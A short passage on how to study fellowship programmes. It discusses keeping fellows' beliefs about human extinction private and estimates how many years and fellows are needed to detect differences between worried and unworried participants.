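Records of fellows' beliefs need special care, because a leaked list of those who fear human extinction could end careers. An outside researcher could hold fellows' individual answers and publish only totals.

A single programme would need years to learn how worried and unworried fellows differ. It would need about 36 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.66 standard deviations, which would take nearly four years with 20 fellows a year, half of them worried. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 17 years, so programmes would do better to pool their results. A programme that admits only worried people would have nobody to compare them with.
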